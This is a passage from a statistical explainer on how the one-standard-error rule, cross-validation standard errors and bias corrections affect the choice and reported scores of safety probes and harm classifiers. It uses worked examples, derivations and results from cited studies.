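The standard errors in the scat example come from the variation among the 50 repetitions. All 50 use the same samples and differ only in how they divide them into folds, so the standard errors measure how much the score depends on the division. They leave out sampling error, which is how much the score would change if researchers collected new samples.

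Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case. It can divide the data in only one way, so if training involves no randomness, every repetition gives the same score. The variation between repetitions is then zero, even for a dataset of 20 prompts whose score is highly uncertain.

For one of the two-predictor models of the scat data, the standard deviation of MCC between splits was about a quarter of the standard error expected from the sample size. The 50 MCC values had a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.025. There were 91 complete samples, divided almost evenly between the two families. When the classes are balanced, MCC is roughly twice the accuracy minus one, so an MCC of 0.34 corresponds to an accuracy of about 67 per cent. With 91 independent samples, that accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 points, which is about 0.10 on the MCC scale.

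The correlation has a similar weakness. Calculated across repetitions, it measures whether two models respond alike to the same division of the data, not whether they fail on the same samples. Together, the two problems could make the band too wide or too narrow, but a standard error four times too small will usually make it too narrow. A wider band might well have included the one-predictor model, which fell just outside.

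The bootstrap is a better option for AUROC, F1 or a detection rate, and the review lists it among the ways to estimate the variances. A team stores each candidate's prediction for each prompt, made when that prompt was left out of training. It then resamples the prompts with replacement to form a new set of the original size and calculates every candidate's score on that set. Repeating the resampling and scoring a thousand times gives the standard errors of the scores and the correlations between them. This method leaves out the variation from training on different prompts. It also treats the prompts as unrelated, so paraphrases need separate treatment.

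### How accurate the standard error is

Even the standard error over folds is only an approximation, because its formula assumes that the fold scores are independent, and they aren't when the training sets overlap. In *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, Chen and Yang (2021) proved that, for regression, the formula becomes accurate as the sample size n grows if the fourth power of the model's estimation error shrinks faster than 1/n. Simple models with plenty of data meet this condition, but models whose error shrinks slowly may not.

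They then checked the formula by simulation. They generated datasets of 100 or 1,000 observations with 30 or 1,000 predictors, and fitted them with two kinds of penalised regression, the lasso, which can drop predictors completely, and ridge regression, which only shrinks their weights. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets and divided the average standard error from the formula by the actual standard deviation of the cross-validated error. A ratio of 1 means the formula is right on average. The table gives the smallest and largest ratios over 144 settings for each number of folds.

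| Folds | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 1.49 |

The standard error was more than 100 per cent too high only with two folds, which few teams use. It was more than 50 per cent too low in some settings with ten or 20 folds. The worst of these had 1,000 predictors and 100 noisy observations. A probe on thousands of activations, trained on a few hundred prompts, also has far more predictors than observations. The estimates were better with five folds, mostly between 0.9 and 1.4 times the true value, but Chen and Yang found no clear pattern that would let a user predict the error. The modified rule multiplies the same standard error by √(1 − ρ), so its band is wrong by the same proportion.

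### Simpler models and worse predictions

An inaccurate band might still lead to good choices, so Chen and Yang also compared the original rule with choosing the model with the lowest cross-validated error. The results depended on the goal. When only a few predictors mattered, the rule was often much better at identifying exactly those predictors. In the most favourable settings, among the datasets on which the two methods disagreed, its success rate was 85 to 95 percentage points higher. When every pair of predictors was equally correlated, there was almost no difference. When all the predictors mattered, choosing the model with the lowest error sometimes worked better.

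The rule often chose a model that predicted worse than the lowest-error model. In simulations with strong predictors, little noise and 100 observations, the lowest-error model predicted better in up to 100 per cent of runs. The differences were small on real data. Chen and Yang split a dataset of Boston house prices at random 500 times, and the lowest-error model predicted better in 52 to 57 per cent of the splits. On data about gene activity in 120 rats, it predicted better in 56 to 59 per cent. The rule gave a noticeably simpler model of house prices with little loss in predictive accuracy, keeping about 8 of the 13 variables on average, against 11 for the lowest-error model.

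*One standard error cross validation criterion for tuning a classification prediction model*, a Utrecht University thesis, found that the regression results largely hold for logistic models too. The formula generally underestimated the standard error. Even so, the rule kept fewer of the truly relevant predictors than choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error did, and its models usually predicted new data worse. The rule did well when the predictors were correlated and their effects tapered off from strong to weak. A language model's activations are correlated, so the rule might work well for probes, although nobody appears to have tested this.

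The rule can strongly favour small models. In one example from *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it selected models half the size of the lowest-error choice. In a simulation based on diabetes data, using the rule was equivalent to tuning the model with a training set of about 23 per cent of the data.

A simpler harm classifier may miss more attacks. Suppose the best candidate detects 80 of 100 harmful prompts, with a standard error of 4 points. The original rule would accept a simpler candidate that detects 76. With only 25 harmful prompts, the standard error would be 8 points, and the rule would accept a detection rate of 72 per cent. The less evidence a team has, the more performance the rule allows it to give up. This is reasonable if the simpler candidate is probably just as good, but hard to defend if the apparent loss is real. The more the candidates detect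 the same prompts, the more the modified rule reduces this problem.

### Counting resonances in tantalum

One of the few direct comparisons between the original rule and a correlation-aware version comes from nuclear physics. The probability that a neutron reacts with an atomic nucleus jumps at particular energies, called resonances. Physicists need to count the resonances, but measurement noise can look like a small one. The fitting program in *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (Fritsch, Walton and colleagues, 2025) starts with far too many resonances, removes them one at a time, and uses five-fold cross-validation to decide how many to keep.

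An earlier version of the program used the original rule, which kept too few resonances, and the problem grew with the number of data points. Fritsch and colleagues replaced it with what they describe as the modified rule of Yates and colleagues. They tested both rules on synthetic data for the metal tantalum, where the true resonances are known. The original rule significantly underestimated the number of resonances, while the modified rule came very close to the true number, especially at energies below 1.5 keV.

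This supports the diagnosis that ignoring shared errors leads to models that are too simple, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. Fritsch and colleagues subtract one model's score from the other's in each fold, take the standard error of the five differences, and treat a model as comparable if the average difference is below 1.0 of these standard errors. This band is about 1.4 times as wide as the adjusted one. They tried several thresholds on the synthetic data and kept 1.0 because it gave about the right number of resonances, so the good match on those data is partly due to tuning.

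On real measurements, the program with the new rule found more resonances than the standard reference evaluation, many of them very small. Fritsch and colleagues attribute the excess to structure in the data that their model of the experiment doesn't capture. A narrow band does little to prevent this kind of error, because a complex model can improve its score by fitting the same flaw in the training and validation folds. Safety datasets can have comparable flaws, such as harmful prompts that all come from one source and share its formatting. A more complex probe that learns the formatting will score consistently higher, and a correlation adjustment won't identify the formatting as the cause.

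### What "simplest" means for a safety classifier

Both rules require the candidates to be ranked by simplicity. The ranking is by number of questions for decision trees and by number of peaks for resonances. Among probes that differ only in their penalty, those with a stronger penalty are simpler. A probe that uses 50 activations is also simpler than one that uses 500.

Most of the other settings in a probe search can't be ordered from simplest to most complex. A linear probe has the same number of weights on layer 12 as on layer 20, so neither choice is simpler. Two prompts for a guard model may differ only in wording, and two fine-tuned versions of one model have the same number of parameters. Training from 100 random starting points, as Kramár and colleagues did, gives 100 equally simple probes. Raising a classifier's threshold makes it flag less but doesn't make it simpler.

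Ordering by simplicity leaves many ties in Jiao and Anderson's search. Two of their pooling methods give the probe one list of activations, and the third gives it two lists and so twice as many weights. If pooling methods are ordered by the number of weights and penalties by strength, the simplest group is the single-list probes with the strongest penalty. That group has 72 members, one for each of the two single-list methods at each of the 36 layers. If several of them are close enough to the best score, the rule can't choose between them. Taking the highest scorer brings back selection by the maximum, as with the 45 pairs of predictors in the scat example. Penalties on different layers aren't fully comparable either, because the same penalty restricts a probe less where the activations are larger, unless the team first rescales the activations.

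When there are two ordered settings, the team must also specify which takes priority. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026), an econometrics paper, applies the original rule to pairs of settings that control how much the method smooths the data and how many terms it uses. Among the pairs within one standard error of the best, it selects those with the most smoothing, and then the one with the fewest terms. Putting the number of terms first could lead to a different pair.

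The rule can also be used to choose between two methods if one is clearly more cautious. *Honesty in Causal Forests* applies it to two ways of estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. One is "honest" estimation, which uses one set of data to form groups and another to estimate the effects within them. The paper treats this as the simpler option and selects it whenever its error is within one standard error of the other method's.

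Where complexity doesn't put the candidates in order, a team could rank them by the computation they need for each prompt, by their latency (how long they take to respond), or by the number of activations they must store. Ranking by latency does put earlier layers before later ones, because a monitor on an earlier layer can raise an alarm before the language model has finished its computation. This gives a practical reason for the preference for earlier layers in *TRACE* and in Bajwa and Poesio's work.

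But a cheap classifier isn't always statistically simple. A linear probe with 4,000 weights, trained on 500 prompts, costs almost nothing to run but can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. A large guard model with a fixed prompt costs far more to run, yet it may have no settings that the team fitted to those 500 prompts. Ranking the two by cost would put the probe first, even though it has the higher risk of overfitting. If the rule favors cheaper candidates, it saves money, but the argument that simpler candidates are less likely to have won by luck no longer automatically applies.

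In that case a standard error is also an odd measure of how much performance to give up, because the value of a faster monitor doesn't depend on how many validation prompts the team had. A fixed tolerance, such as half a percentage point of detection rate, would express the trade-off more directly. The team could then use the standard error of the difference to judge whether the data are good enough to tell if a candidate meets that tolerance.

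Whichever order a team uses to rank candidates by simplicity, it should write that order down before it sees any scores, including the priority of each setting and how to break ties. Otherwise it can pick a favourite from the candidates inside the band and then find a definition of simplicity that justifies the choice. For example, if the team ranks by latency and then by penalty strength, it can state this in the file that lists the candidates. It can also name a default there for candidates that remain tied, such as the middle layer or the first random starting point.

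Averaging predictions is another option when the candidates have no order. Yates and colleagues suggest combining the predictions of models that have similar scores but a low correlation, because their errors may partly cancel. Two probes on distant layers might qualify. Yates and colleagues also advise against applying any band mechanically, and recommend publishing the scores of all candidates with their variation and correlations, so readers can judge how close the choice was.

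## What the rule does to the score that is reported

Both versions of the rule sometimes pass over the highest scorer, which reduces selection optimism but does not remove it. If the prompts are independent and the scores are roughly normally distributed, we can calculate how much optimism remains.

### Two equally good candidates

Suppose a simple and a complex candidate have the same true performance μ and private luck of size t. The calculation can again leave out shared luck, so the simple candidate's score is μ + tZ₁ and the complex one's is μ + tZ₂.

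1. Write the width of the band as c × t. The rule chooses the complex candidate only if D = Z₂ − Z₁ is greater than c.
2. The chosen candidate's luck is Z₁ if D is at most c. Otherwise it is Z₂, which equals Z₁ + D.
3. Z₁ averages zero over all datasets. The expected luck is therefore the average of a quantity that equals D when D is above c, and zero when it isn't.
4. D has a normal distribution with standard deviation √2, and for that distribution the average is √2 × φ(c/√2).

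This gives

selection optimism = t × √2 × φ(c/√2), or about 0.56t × e^(−c²/4).

Choosing the highest score corresponds to c = 0. The modified rule's band is t, so c = 1, and a band of one standard error of the difference has c = √2. The original rule has c = 1/√(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the scores, so c = 2 when r = 0.75. The last column uses the earlier example of 1,000 prompts and 90 per cent accuracy, where t is 0.47 points.

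| How the team chooses | c | Chance of choosing the complex candidate | Selection optimism | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 50% | 0.56t | 0.27 |
| Modified rule | 1 | 24% | 0.44t | 0.21 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.41 | 16% | 0.34t | 0.16 |
| Original rule, correlation 0.75 | 2 | 8% | 0.21t | 0.10 |

The modified rule therefore removes only 22 per cent of the optimism, and the original rule removes 63 per cent.

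These averages cover both possible selections, but the score is inflated much more when the rule selects the complex candidate. Under the modified rule, the selected candidate's score is too high by 0.29t on average when it is the simple candidate and by 0.92t when it is the complex one. The second figure is larger because a complex candidate that is no better than the simple one needs a lot of luck to beat it by more than the band. Under the original rule, the two figures are 0.11t and 1.32t.

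Yates and colleagues write that when the modified rule selects the top scorer, this gives some assurance that the top scorer isn't overfitted. This is reasonable for the choice of candidate, since a truly better candidate will clear the band more often. But the selection gives no similar assurance about the score. If the candidates are equally good, the score is more inflated when the rule selects the top scorer than it would be on average without any rule.

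### Ten equally good candidates

With more candidates, the result depends on how simplicity relates to luck. Suppose the two are unrelated, so that the simplest candidate inside the band is equally likely to be any of those inside it. If the luckiest of ten candidates has luck x, three quantities are needed:

- p(x) = 1 − Φ(x − c)/Φ(x), the probability that any other given candidate is inside the band;
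- a(x) = [φ(x − c) − φ(x)] / [Φ(x) − Φ(x − c)], the average luck of the other candidates inside the band;
- q(x) = [1 − (1 − p(x))¹⁰] / (10 × p(x)), the probability that the top scorer is also the simplest candidate inside the band.

The density of the highest of ten draws is 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹, so the expected luck of the chosen candidate is

∫ 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹ × [ q(x) × x + (1 − q(x)) × a(x) ] dx,

taken over all values of x. Numerical integration gives these results:

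| How the team chooses | Average number of candidates inside the band | Selection optimism | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 1.54t | 0.73 |
| Modified rule | 3.4 | 1.2t | 0.57 |
| Standard error of the difference | 4.8 | 0.95t | 0.45 |
| Original rule, correlation 0.75 | 6.7 | 0.61t | 0.29 |

In the example, the probe chosen by the modified rule scores 90.6 per cent on average, compared with 90.7 per cent for the highest-scoring probe. The modified rule again removes 22 per cent of the optimism. The remaining optimism is more than twice that from picking the better of two candidates without a rule.

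One reason is that the width of the band doesn't depend on how many candidates the team tried. As that number grows, the best score rises by luck, and any particular simple candidate becomes less likely to be within one standard error of it. With ten equal candidates, the simplest is inside the modified band in only 34 per cent of datasets. McLatchie and Vehtari use a threshold that grows with the number of candidates. They treat models as practically equivalent to a baseline if the best apparent improvement is smaller than the spread of the differences multiplied by the expected maximum of as many random draws as there are candidates. The threshold is about 1.6 times the spread for ten candidates and about 2.6 times for 100.

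Ties in simplicity also weaken the rule. In Jiao and Anderson's search, 72 of the 648 probes shared the simplest description. Suppose all 648 were equally good and the team broke ties by taking the higher score. The probe it chose would score at least as high as the best of those 72, so the selection optimism would be at least 2.4t, compared with 3.1t if the team took the highest score overall. Naming a default in advance avoids this source of optimism.

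### How wide the band would have to be

The factor e^(−c²/4) shrinks as the band widens but never reaches zero. A team could require the complex candidate to lead by 1.6 standard errors of the difference, as in a one-sided 5 per cent test. With two equal candidates, this would still leave 0.16t of optimism, compared with 0.34t at one standard error of the difference. *Honesty in Causal Forests* found that the performance of its own rule was robust to the choice of threshold, but the inflation of the score is more sensitive to that choice.

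For very similar candidates, the original rule removes almost all of the optimism. At a correlation of 0.95, its band is 4.5t wide and the remaining optimism is 0.004t. But at that correlation, if the two candidates are equally good, the rule chooses the complex one in fewer than one in 1,000 datasets. The score is nearly unbiased because the data have almost no influence on the choice, so a team could get the same result by choosing the simple candidate in advance.

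The modified rule's main advantage is that it avoids many needlessly simple choices, because a smaller difference in score is enough for it to select the more complex candidate. But these smaller differences are partly luck, so the rule also leaves more optimism in the reported score. When the two candidates in the 1,000-prompt example are equal, it leaves about twice as much as the original rule.

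### When the simpler candidate is truly worse

So far the candidates have been equally good, which is the case most favourable to a preference for simplicity, apart from cases where the simple candidate is actually better. Now let the complex candidate have a true lead of δ, let b be the width of the band, and let θ = t√2 be the standard error of the difference. The same steps as before give

selection optimism = θ × φ((b − δ)/θ).

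Without a band, the optimism is greatest when the candidates are equal. Adding a band moves this maximum to the point where the complex candidate's true lead equals the band's width, because luck then decides which candidate is chosen, with even odds. The table gives the optimism in points for the 1,000-prompt example.

| True lead of the complex candidate (points) | Highest score | Modified rule | Original rule |
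|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Once the true lead is more than half the width of the band, the rule inflates the score more than choosing the highest scorer would. With a one-point lead, the original rule triples the inflation and lowers true accuracy by 0.47 points on average. A simple candidate may score below the best because it was less lucky or because it is a worse classifier, and the team can't tell from the score how much of the gap is due to each. It is therefore a mistake to treat the whole gap between the best score and the chosen one as optimism that the rule has removed.

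If the simple candidate is better, δ is negative and the optimism is lower than in the first row. This can happen when the extra complexity only fits noise, which is the case the rule is meant for.

Near-perfect scores can hide such a real difference. With 100 examples per class, Mishra and colleagues' probes reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every penalty strength. A preference for simplicity would then select the strongest penalty, where the probe became little more than the difference between the average harmful and average benign activations. In a related comparison with 2,000 examples, a difference-of-averages direction had an AUROC of 0.741, while a direction learned by a probe on one layer reached 0.806. Mishra and colleagues break ties in the opposite direction from the one-standard-error rule. They treat scores within 0.001 of each other as tied and prefer the candidate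 with the lowest log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes. They break any remaining ties by choosing the weakest penalty, and then the middle layer.

### What the rule's designers promise

Nobody designed the rule to correct a score, so it would be unfair to call any of this a failure of the rule. Breiman and colleagues wanted smaller and more stable trees. Yates, Richards and Brook introduced the modified version to reduce overfitting and make spurious effects less likely in the selected model. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* describes only one effect of the rule as certain, which is that it produces sparser models than minimising the cross-validated error does.

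In their review, Yates and colleagues also warn that researchers often refit the selected model on all the data and interpret it as if no selection had taken place, which tends to exaggerate effects and make uncertainty intervals too narrow. In the animal droppings example, the effect of the carbon–nitrogen ratio was appreciably larger when they fitted the one-predictor model as if they had chosen it in advance than when they used a method that takes the selection into account.

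The warning is about a model's coefficients, but the same example suggests that it applies to scores. For each number of predictors, the best model had a mean MCC above 0.3, while nested cross-validation gave 0.25. Selection optimism explains only part of this drop, because the nested version also tuned the threshold and chose the predictors using less data. Even 0.25 may be slightly too high. To save computing time, Yates and colleagues considered only the top tenth of the 1,024 models, ranked by their scores on all the samples, so the samples in the outer test folds had already influenced the shortlist.

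### Reporting the chosen candidate's own score

A team that has applied the rule still has to decide which score to publish. The most natural option is the cross-validated score of the candidate it chose. This score at least estimates the performance of the right classifier, and its expected inflation is the selection optimism calculated above.

Whether that inflation matters depends on how the score is used. McLatchie and Vehtari call selection-induced bias negligible when it is small compared with the standard error of the score, which is 0.95 points in the example. With two candidates, the modified rule inflates the score by 0.21 points, about a fifth of the standard error, which many readers would accept. With ten, the inflation is 0.57 points, or 60 per cent of the standard error, and a comparison with a rival classifier that the team tested only once would be noticeably unfair.

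### Reporting the best score but deploying the simpler candidate

A team might instead publish the highest score from its search and then deploy the simpler candidate, on the grounds that the two are statistically indistinguishable. The rule then does not reduce the overstatement in the published score. If the candidates are equally good, the overstatement is the full 0.56t with two candidates and 1.54t with ten, however wide the band is.

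If the team publishes the best score but deploys a simpler candidate that is worse, the published score is also too high by the difference in their true performance. For example, if there are two candidates and the complex one is truly better by a point, then under the original rule the best score overstates the deployed classifier's performance by 0.49 points on average, and the chosen candidate's own score overstates it by 0.27. When two scores are within one standard error, the data don't clearly separate the candidates, but one may still perform better.

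The same mismatch can arise when a team uses one kind of probe to choose a setting for another. Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer with a probe based on the difference between class averages, because it is quick to compute, and then trained five types of probe on that layer. For high-stakes conversations, the probe used for selection had an AUROC of 0.949 on the chosen layer. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the five probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996, so reporting 0.949 for all of them would have overstated some scores and understated others. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this by scoring each probe separately on other data.

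### Subtracting one standard error

A team might subtract one standard error from the best score and publish the result as a conservative figure. How conservative it is depends on which standard error the team uses and how many candidates it tried.

Subtracting the adjusted standard error, t, from the best score offsets its expected inflation for up to three equally good candidates. The expected inflation is 0.85t for three candidates and 1.03t for four. If the candidates' scores are correlated, the full standard error is larger than t, so subtracting it is enough for more candidates. At a correlation of 0.75, it equals 2t, which is enough for about 27. If the scores are independent, it equals t, which is enough for only three.

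Subtracting enough to cover the expected inflation keeps the reported score from being too high on average, but the score can still be too high in many individual datasets, and it has no fixed confidence level. For a single candidate chosen in advance, the score minus one full standard error is above the true performance in 16 per cent of datasets. For the best of ten equally good candidates, this rises to 40 per cent if the scores have a correlation of 0.75 and to 82 per cent if they are independent. If the team subtracts only t, the result is too high in 62 per cent of datasets at a correlation of 0.75. These figures assume that the standard error is accurate, and Chen and Yang's simulations show that the usual formula can be far off.

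In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) used a similar subtraction to make the choice itself. They compared methods for estimating how well an untested decision policy would perform, using records collected under a different policy. They chose the method with the lowest sum of average loss and one standard error, and adding a standard error to a loss is equivalent to subtracting one from a score. This doesn't require ranking the candidates by simplicity, so it could also be used to choose among layers or random starting points. It made their choices much more reliable in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, but gave no further improvement after they had adjusted the sizes of the training and validation sets to the noise in each.

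Subtracting one standard error from each candidate's score before choosing can help a team avoid a candidate with an erratic score, but it doesn't correct the inflation in the winner's score. If all candidates have the same standard error, the subtraction leaves their order unchanged, so the team chooses the same candidate as before, with the same inflation.

A lower confidence bound has to account for every candidate in the search. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With one candidate, a one-sided 95 per cent bound lies 1.64 standard errors below the score. With ten, each bound lies 2.58 standard errors below its candidate's score. All ten bounds then hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence, so the bound is valid for whichever candidate the team chooses, with or without the one-standard-error rule.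 In the example, a winning score of 90.7 per cent would have a lower bound of 88.3 per cent.

Bonferroni bounds are wider than necessary when scores are correlated. To address this, Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, developed a method that reweights the evaluation data using a form of the bootstrap and computes the bounds for all candidates jointly. It works with any way of selecting models and any performance measure that accepts weights. In their simulations, the bounds reliably reached the stated confidence level and were at least comparable to those from standard approaches. With small samples, taking several models to the final evaluation also led to better models than the usual practice of evaluating only one.

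## Two bias corrections that move the score in opposite directions

The one-standard-error rule leaves some selection optimism in the chosen candidate's score, which a team might hope to remove with a formula. Two well-known bias corrections address different biases. The correction in Burman (1989), *A comparative study of ordinary cross-validation…*, usually makes the reported score better, because it adjusts for training on fewer prompts than the final classifier will have. The correction in Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, makes the score worse, because it adjusts for picking the best of many candidates.

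The two corrections are easy to confuse because Yates and colleagues recommend bias-corrected cross-validation alongside the modified rule. They mean Burman's correction, which doesn't address selection. A team that applies it to remove selection optimism will usually inflate the score further. The formulas below use error, as both papers do, so lower is better.

### Training-size bias

With five folds, each version of a candidate trains on 80 per cent of the prompts, but the deployed classifier trains on all of them. More data usually helps, so the cross-validated error tends to be too high. Arlot (2017), in *Validation croisée*, describes a simple case in which the expected error after training on n prompts is α + β/n. Here α is the error that no amount of data would remove, and β/n is the error due to limited data. K-fold cross-validation then overstates the error by

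training-size bias = (β/n) × 1/(K − 1).

If α is 6 per cent and β/n is 4 per cent, the deployed classifier has an error of 10 per cent. The cross-validation estimate averages 11 per cent with five folds and 10.4 per cent with ten. Repeating five-fold cross-validation with new splits doesn't reduce this gap, because every training set still contains 80 per cent of the prompts.

A team can check for this bias by training on less data. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) found that, on artificial data, cross-validated AUROC was considerably lower than the AUROC of models trained on the whole sample. The AUROC of models trained on 90 per cent of the sample was much closer to the cross-validated figures, so most of the gap came from the smaller training sets.

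Training-size bias and selection optimism partly cancel. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018) point out in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* that nobody knows in advance which will be larger. Jiao and Anderson's validation scores came from probes trained on three-quarters of the data, while their test score came from a probe trained on all of it, so the 0.2-point gap between the scores may understate the selection optimism.

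### Burman's correction

Burman's method estimates the training-size bias from classifiers the team has already trained. For one candidate, let CV be its cross-validated error, R the error on all n prompts of the version trained on all of them, and R₋ₖ the error on all n prompts of the version trained without fold k. Then

corrected error = CV + R − (1/K) × (R₋₁ + … + R₋_K).

The last two terms measure how much worse the candidate fits the whole dataset when a fold is missing from training. If leaving out a fold makes a large difference, the candidate probably still benefits from more data, so the correction is large.

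Burman tested the formula by fitting straight lines to curved data, with 40,000 simulated datasets of 12 points each. The true squared error averaged 2.57.

| Folds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 (leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias without correction | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Bias with correction | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | – |

The correction also made the estimates slightly less variable. Burman recommends using it routinely, and avoiding two-fold cross-validation even with the correction. Yates and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than ten folds. With ten or more, the bias is often small enough to ignore, but they suggest checking this by calculating the correction for the simplest and most complex candidates.

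Those two candidates can need very different corrections. In Burman's analysis, the bias grows with the number of parameters, so uncorrected cross-validation penalises complex candidates more than simple ones. Some researchers welcome this penalty as a guard against overfitting. Yates and colleagues prefer to remove it, so that the scores keep their meaning, and to use the modified rule to favour simpler candidates.

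The correction needs a measure averaged over prompts, such as the error rate at a fixed threshold. Yates and colleagues say it generally isn't available for measures based on total counts of right and wrong answers, such as F1. Jiao and Anderson, for example, couldn't have applied this formula prompt by prompt to macro-F1, even though they used only four folds.

### A probe that fits its training data perfectly

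A linear probe with more weights than training prompts can usually classify all those prompts correctly, even if some labels are wrong. Burman's formula then gives a result that has little to do with the value of more data.

The earlier example with three penalty strengths and 500 prompts shows this. Here are its results again, as percentage errors:

| Penalty | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean |
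|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 11.0 |
| Medium | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Weak | 7 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 10.0 |
| Lowest in the fold | 7 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 9.6 |

Suppose the weak-penalty probe always fits its training prompts perfectly.

1. Trained on all 500 prompts, it makes no mistakes on them, so R is zero.
2. Trained without fold 1, it makes mistakes only in fold 1. It gets 7 of the 500 prompts wrong, or 1.4 per cent.
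3. The other four versions get 2.4, 1.8, 2.8 and 1.6 per cent wrong. The average over all five is 2.0 per cent.
4. The corrected error is 10.0 + 0 − 2.0 = 8.0 per cent.

For any probe that fits perfectly, the average in step 3 is CV/K, so

corrected error = CV × (1 − 1/K).

With five folds, the correction always reduces the error by a fifth, and with two folds it would halve the error. The correction doesn't use the true learning curve, which is how the error falls as the training set grows.

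Arlot's analysis shows that Burman's correction is exactly unbiased if the expected gap between true error and training error is proportional to 1/n. When the training error is zero, that gap is the whole true error, so doubling the data would have to halve the error. Under that condition, an error of 10 per cent on 400 prompts becomes 8 per cent on 500, which is the corrected figure. If the error is instead proportional to 1/√n, it falls only to 8.9 per cent, and the corrected figure is 0.9 points too low. If more data no longer helps, the corrected figure is 2 points too low. Safety datasets often contain prompts whose labels are wrong or debatable, which keeps the error from falling to zero however much data is added and makes the 1/n condition implausible.

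The correction can also change which candidate wins. Suppose the medium-penalty probe gets 6.0 per cent of the 500 prompts wrong after training on all of them, and the versions trained without a fold get 5.8 per cent of their training prompts wrong. Those versions then get 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 10.2 = 6.7 per cent of all 500 wrong, and the corrected error is 10.2 + 6.0 − 6.7 = 9.5 per cent. The weak-penalty probe's lead grows from 0.2 to 1.5 points, which exceeds even the original rule's 1.3-point band. The team would then pick the weak-penalty probe, which memorises its training data, because memorising lowers the corrected error just as a steep learning curve would.

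The correction has better support for classifiers that don't depend heavily on any single example. *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* (2022) proves a bound on the correction's error for training methods whose sensitivity to one example shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, including many that use a penalty. Using more folds is a safer way to reduce the bias when the training error is close to zero, so a team should check that error before using the formula.

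### Leave-one-out and the number of folds

Leave-one-out trains on all the prompts but one, so it has almost no training-size bias. It can also be cheap. If a team fits a linear probe by least squares, a single fit gives the error on every left-out prompt:

left-out error on prompt i = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the prediction of the probe trained on all the prompts and hᵢ, the leverage, measures how strongly prompt i influences its own prediction.

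Leave-one-out cross-validation does not protect against selection optimism. Its estimate is almost unbiased for a candidate fixed in advance, but the highest of many scores is still likely to be inflated by chance. When Varma and Simon used leave-one-out to tune support vector machines, the average error appeared to be 41.7 per cent on data where no classifier could do better than 50 per cent. Leave-one-out also doesn't help if a paraphrase of the left-out prompt stays in the training set.

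Leave-one-out cross-validation can go badly wrong even for very simple classifiers. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always predicts the majority class in its training data, tested on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Leaving out an example puts its class in the minority, so every prediction is wrong and the estimated accuracy is 0 instead of 50 per cent. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that this link between the left-out label and the training labels distorts evaluation more generally and makes tuning favour weaker penalties.

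A heavily penalised probe has the same problem. If its weights are nearly zero, its output is roughly the share of harmful prompts in its training data. With 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts, that share is 49/99 when the left-out prompt is harmful and 50/99 when it is benign. Every benign prompt then scores higher than every harmful one, so the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. The effect is worst for the most strongly penalised probes, which count as the simplest under the one-standard-error rule. Using folds with the same class balance as the whole dataset avoids it.

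The evidence on variance is mixed. In linear regression, leave-one-out has the lowest bias and the lowest variance of any number of folds, at least in large samples. For classification, simulation studies often recommend five or ten folds. Yates and colleagues add that minimising the variance of a single score may be the wrong aim when choosing between models, because the choice depends on the differences between scores. They cite work by Arlot and Lerasle on density estimation (estimating a probability distribution from data), in which the variance of those differences was close to its lowest with ten or more folds.

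When leave-one-out takes too much computation, Yates and colleagues advise using at least ten folds if possible. This is especially useful for measures such as F1, for which Burman's correction isn't available.

### Tibshirani and Tibshirani's correction

Tibshirani and Tibshirani estimate selection optimism by treating each fold as a small dataset of its own. They ask how much better the best candidate in that fold did than the candidate with the lowest error overall. If c is the overall winner and Eₖ(j) is the error of candidate j on fold k, then

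estimated optimism = (1/K) × Σₖ [ Eₖ(c) − minⱼ Eₖ(j) ],

and they add this to the winner's cross-validated error. With equal folds, the adjusted error is twice the winner's error minus the average of the lowest errors in each fold. It requires no further training.

In the penalty example, the weak-penalty probe has the lowest overall error, 10.0 per cent, while the average of the lowest errors in each fold is 9.6 per cent. The difference of 0.4 points is the estimated optimism, and adding it to 10.0 gives an adjusted error of 10.4 per cent. The difference comes entirely from fold 2, where the medium penalty did better, and the standard error of the optimism estimate is also 0.4 points.

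They first demonstrated the method on gene activity in 128 tissue samples, 40 of them tumours. They used half the samples to tune a nearest shrunken centroids classifier by ten-fold cross-validation and the other half to test it. The lowest cross-validated error was 4.7 per cent, but the test error was 8 per cent. The correction raised the cross-validated error by 2.7 points, to 7.4 per cent. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3 per cent and the test error 7.8 per cent.

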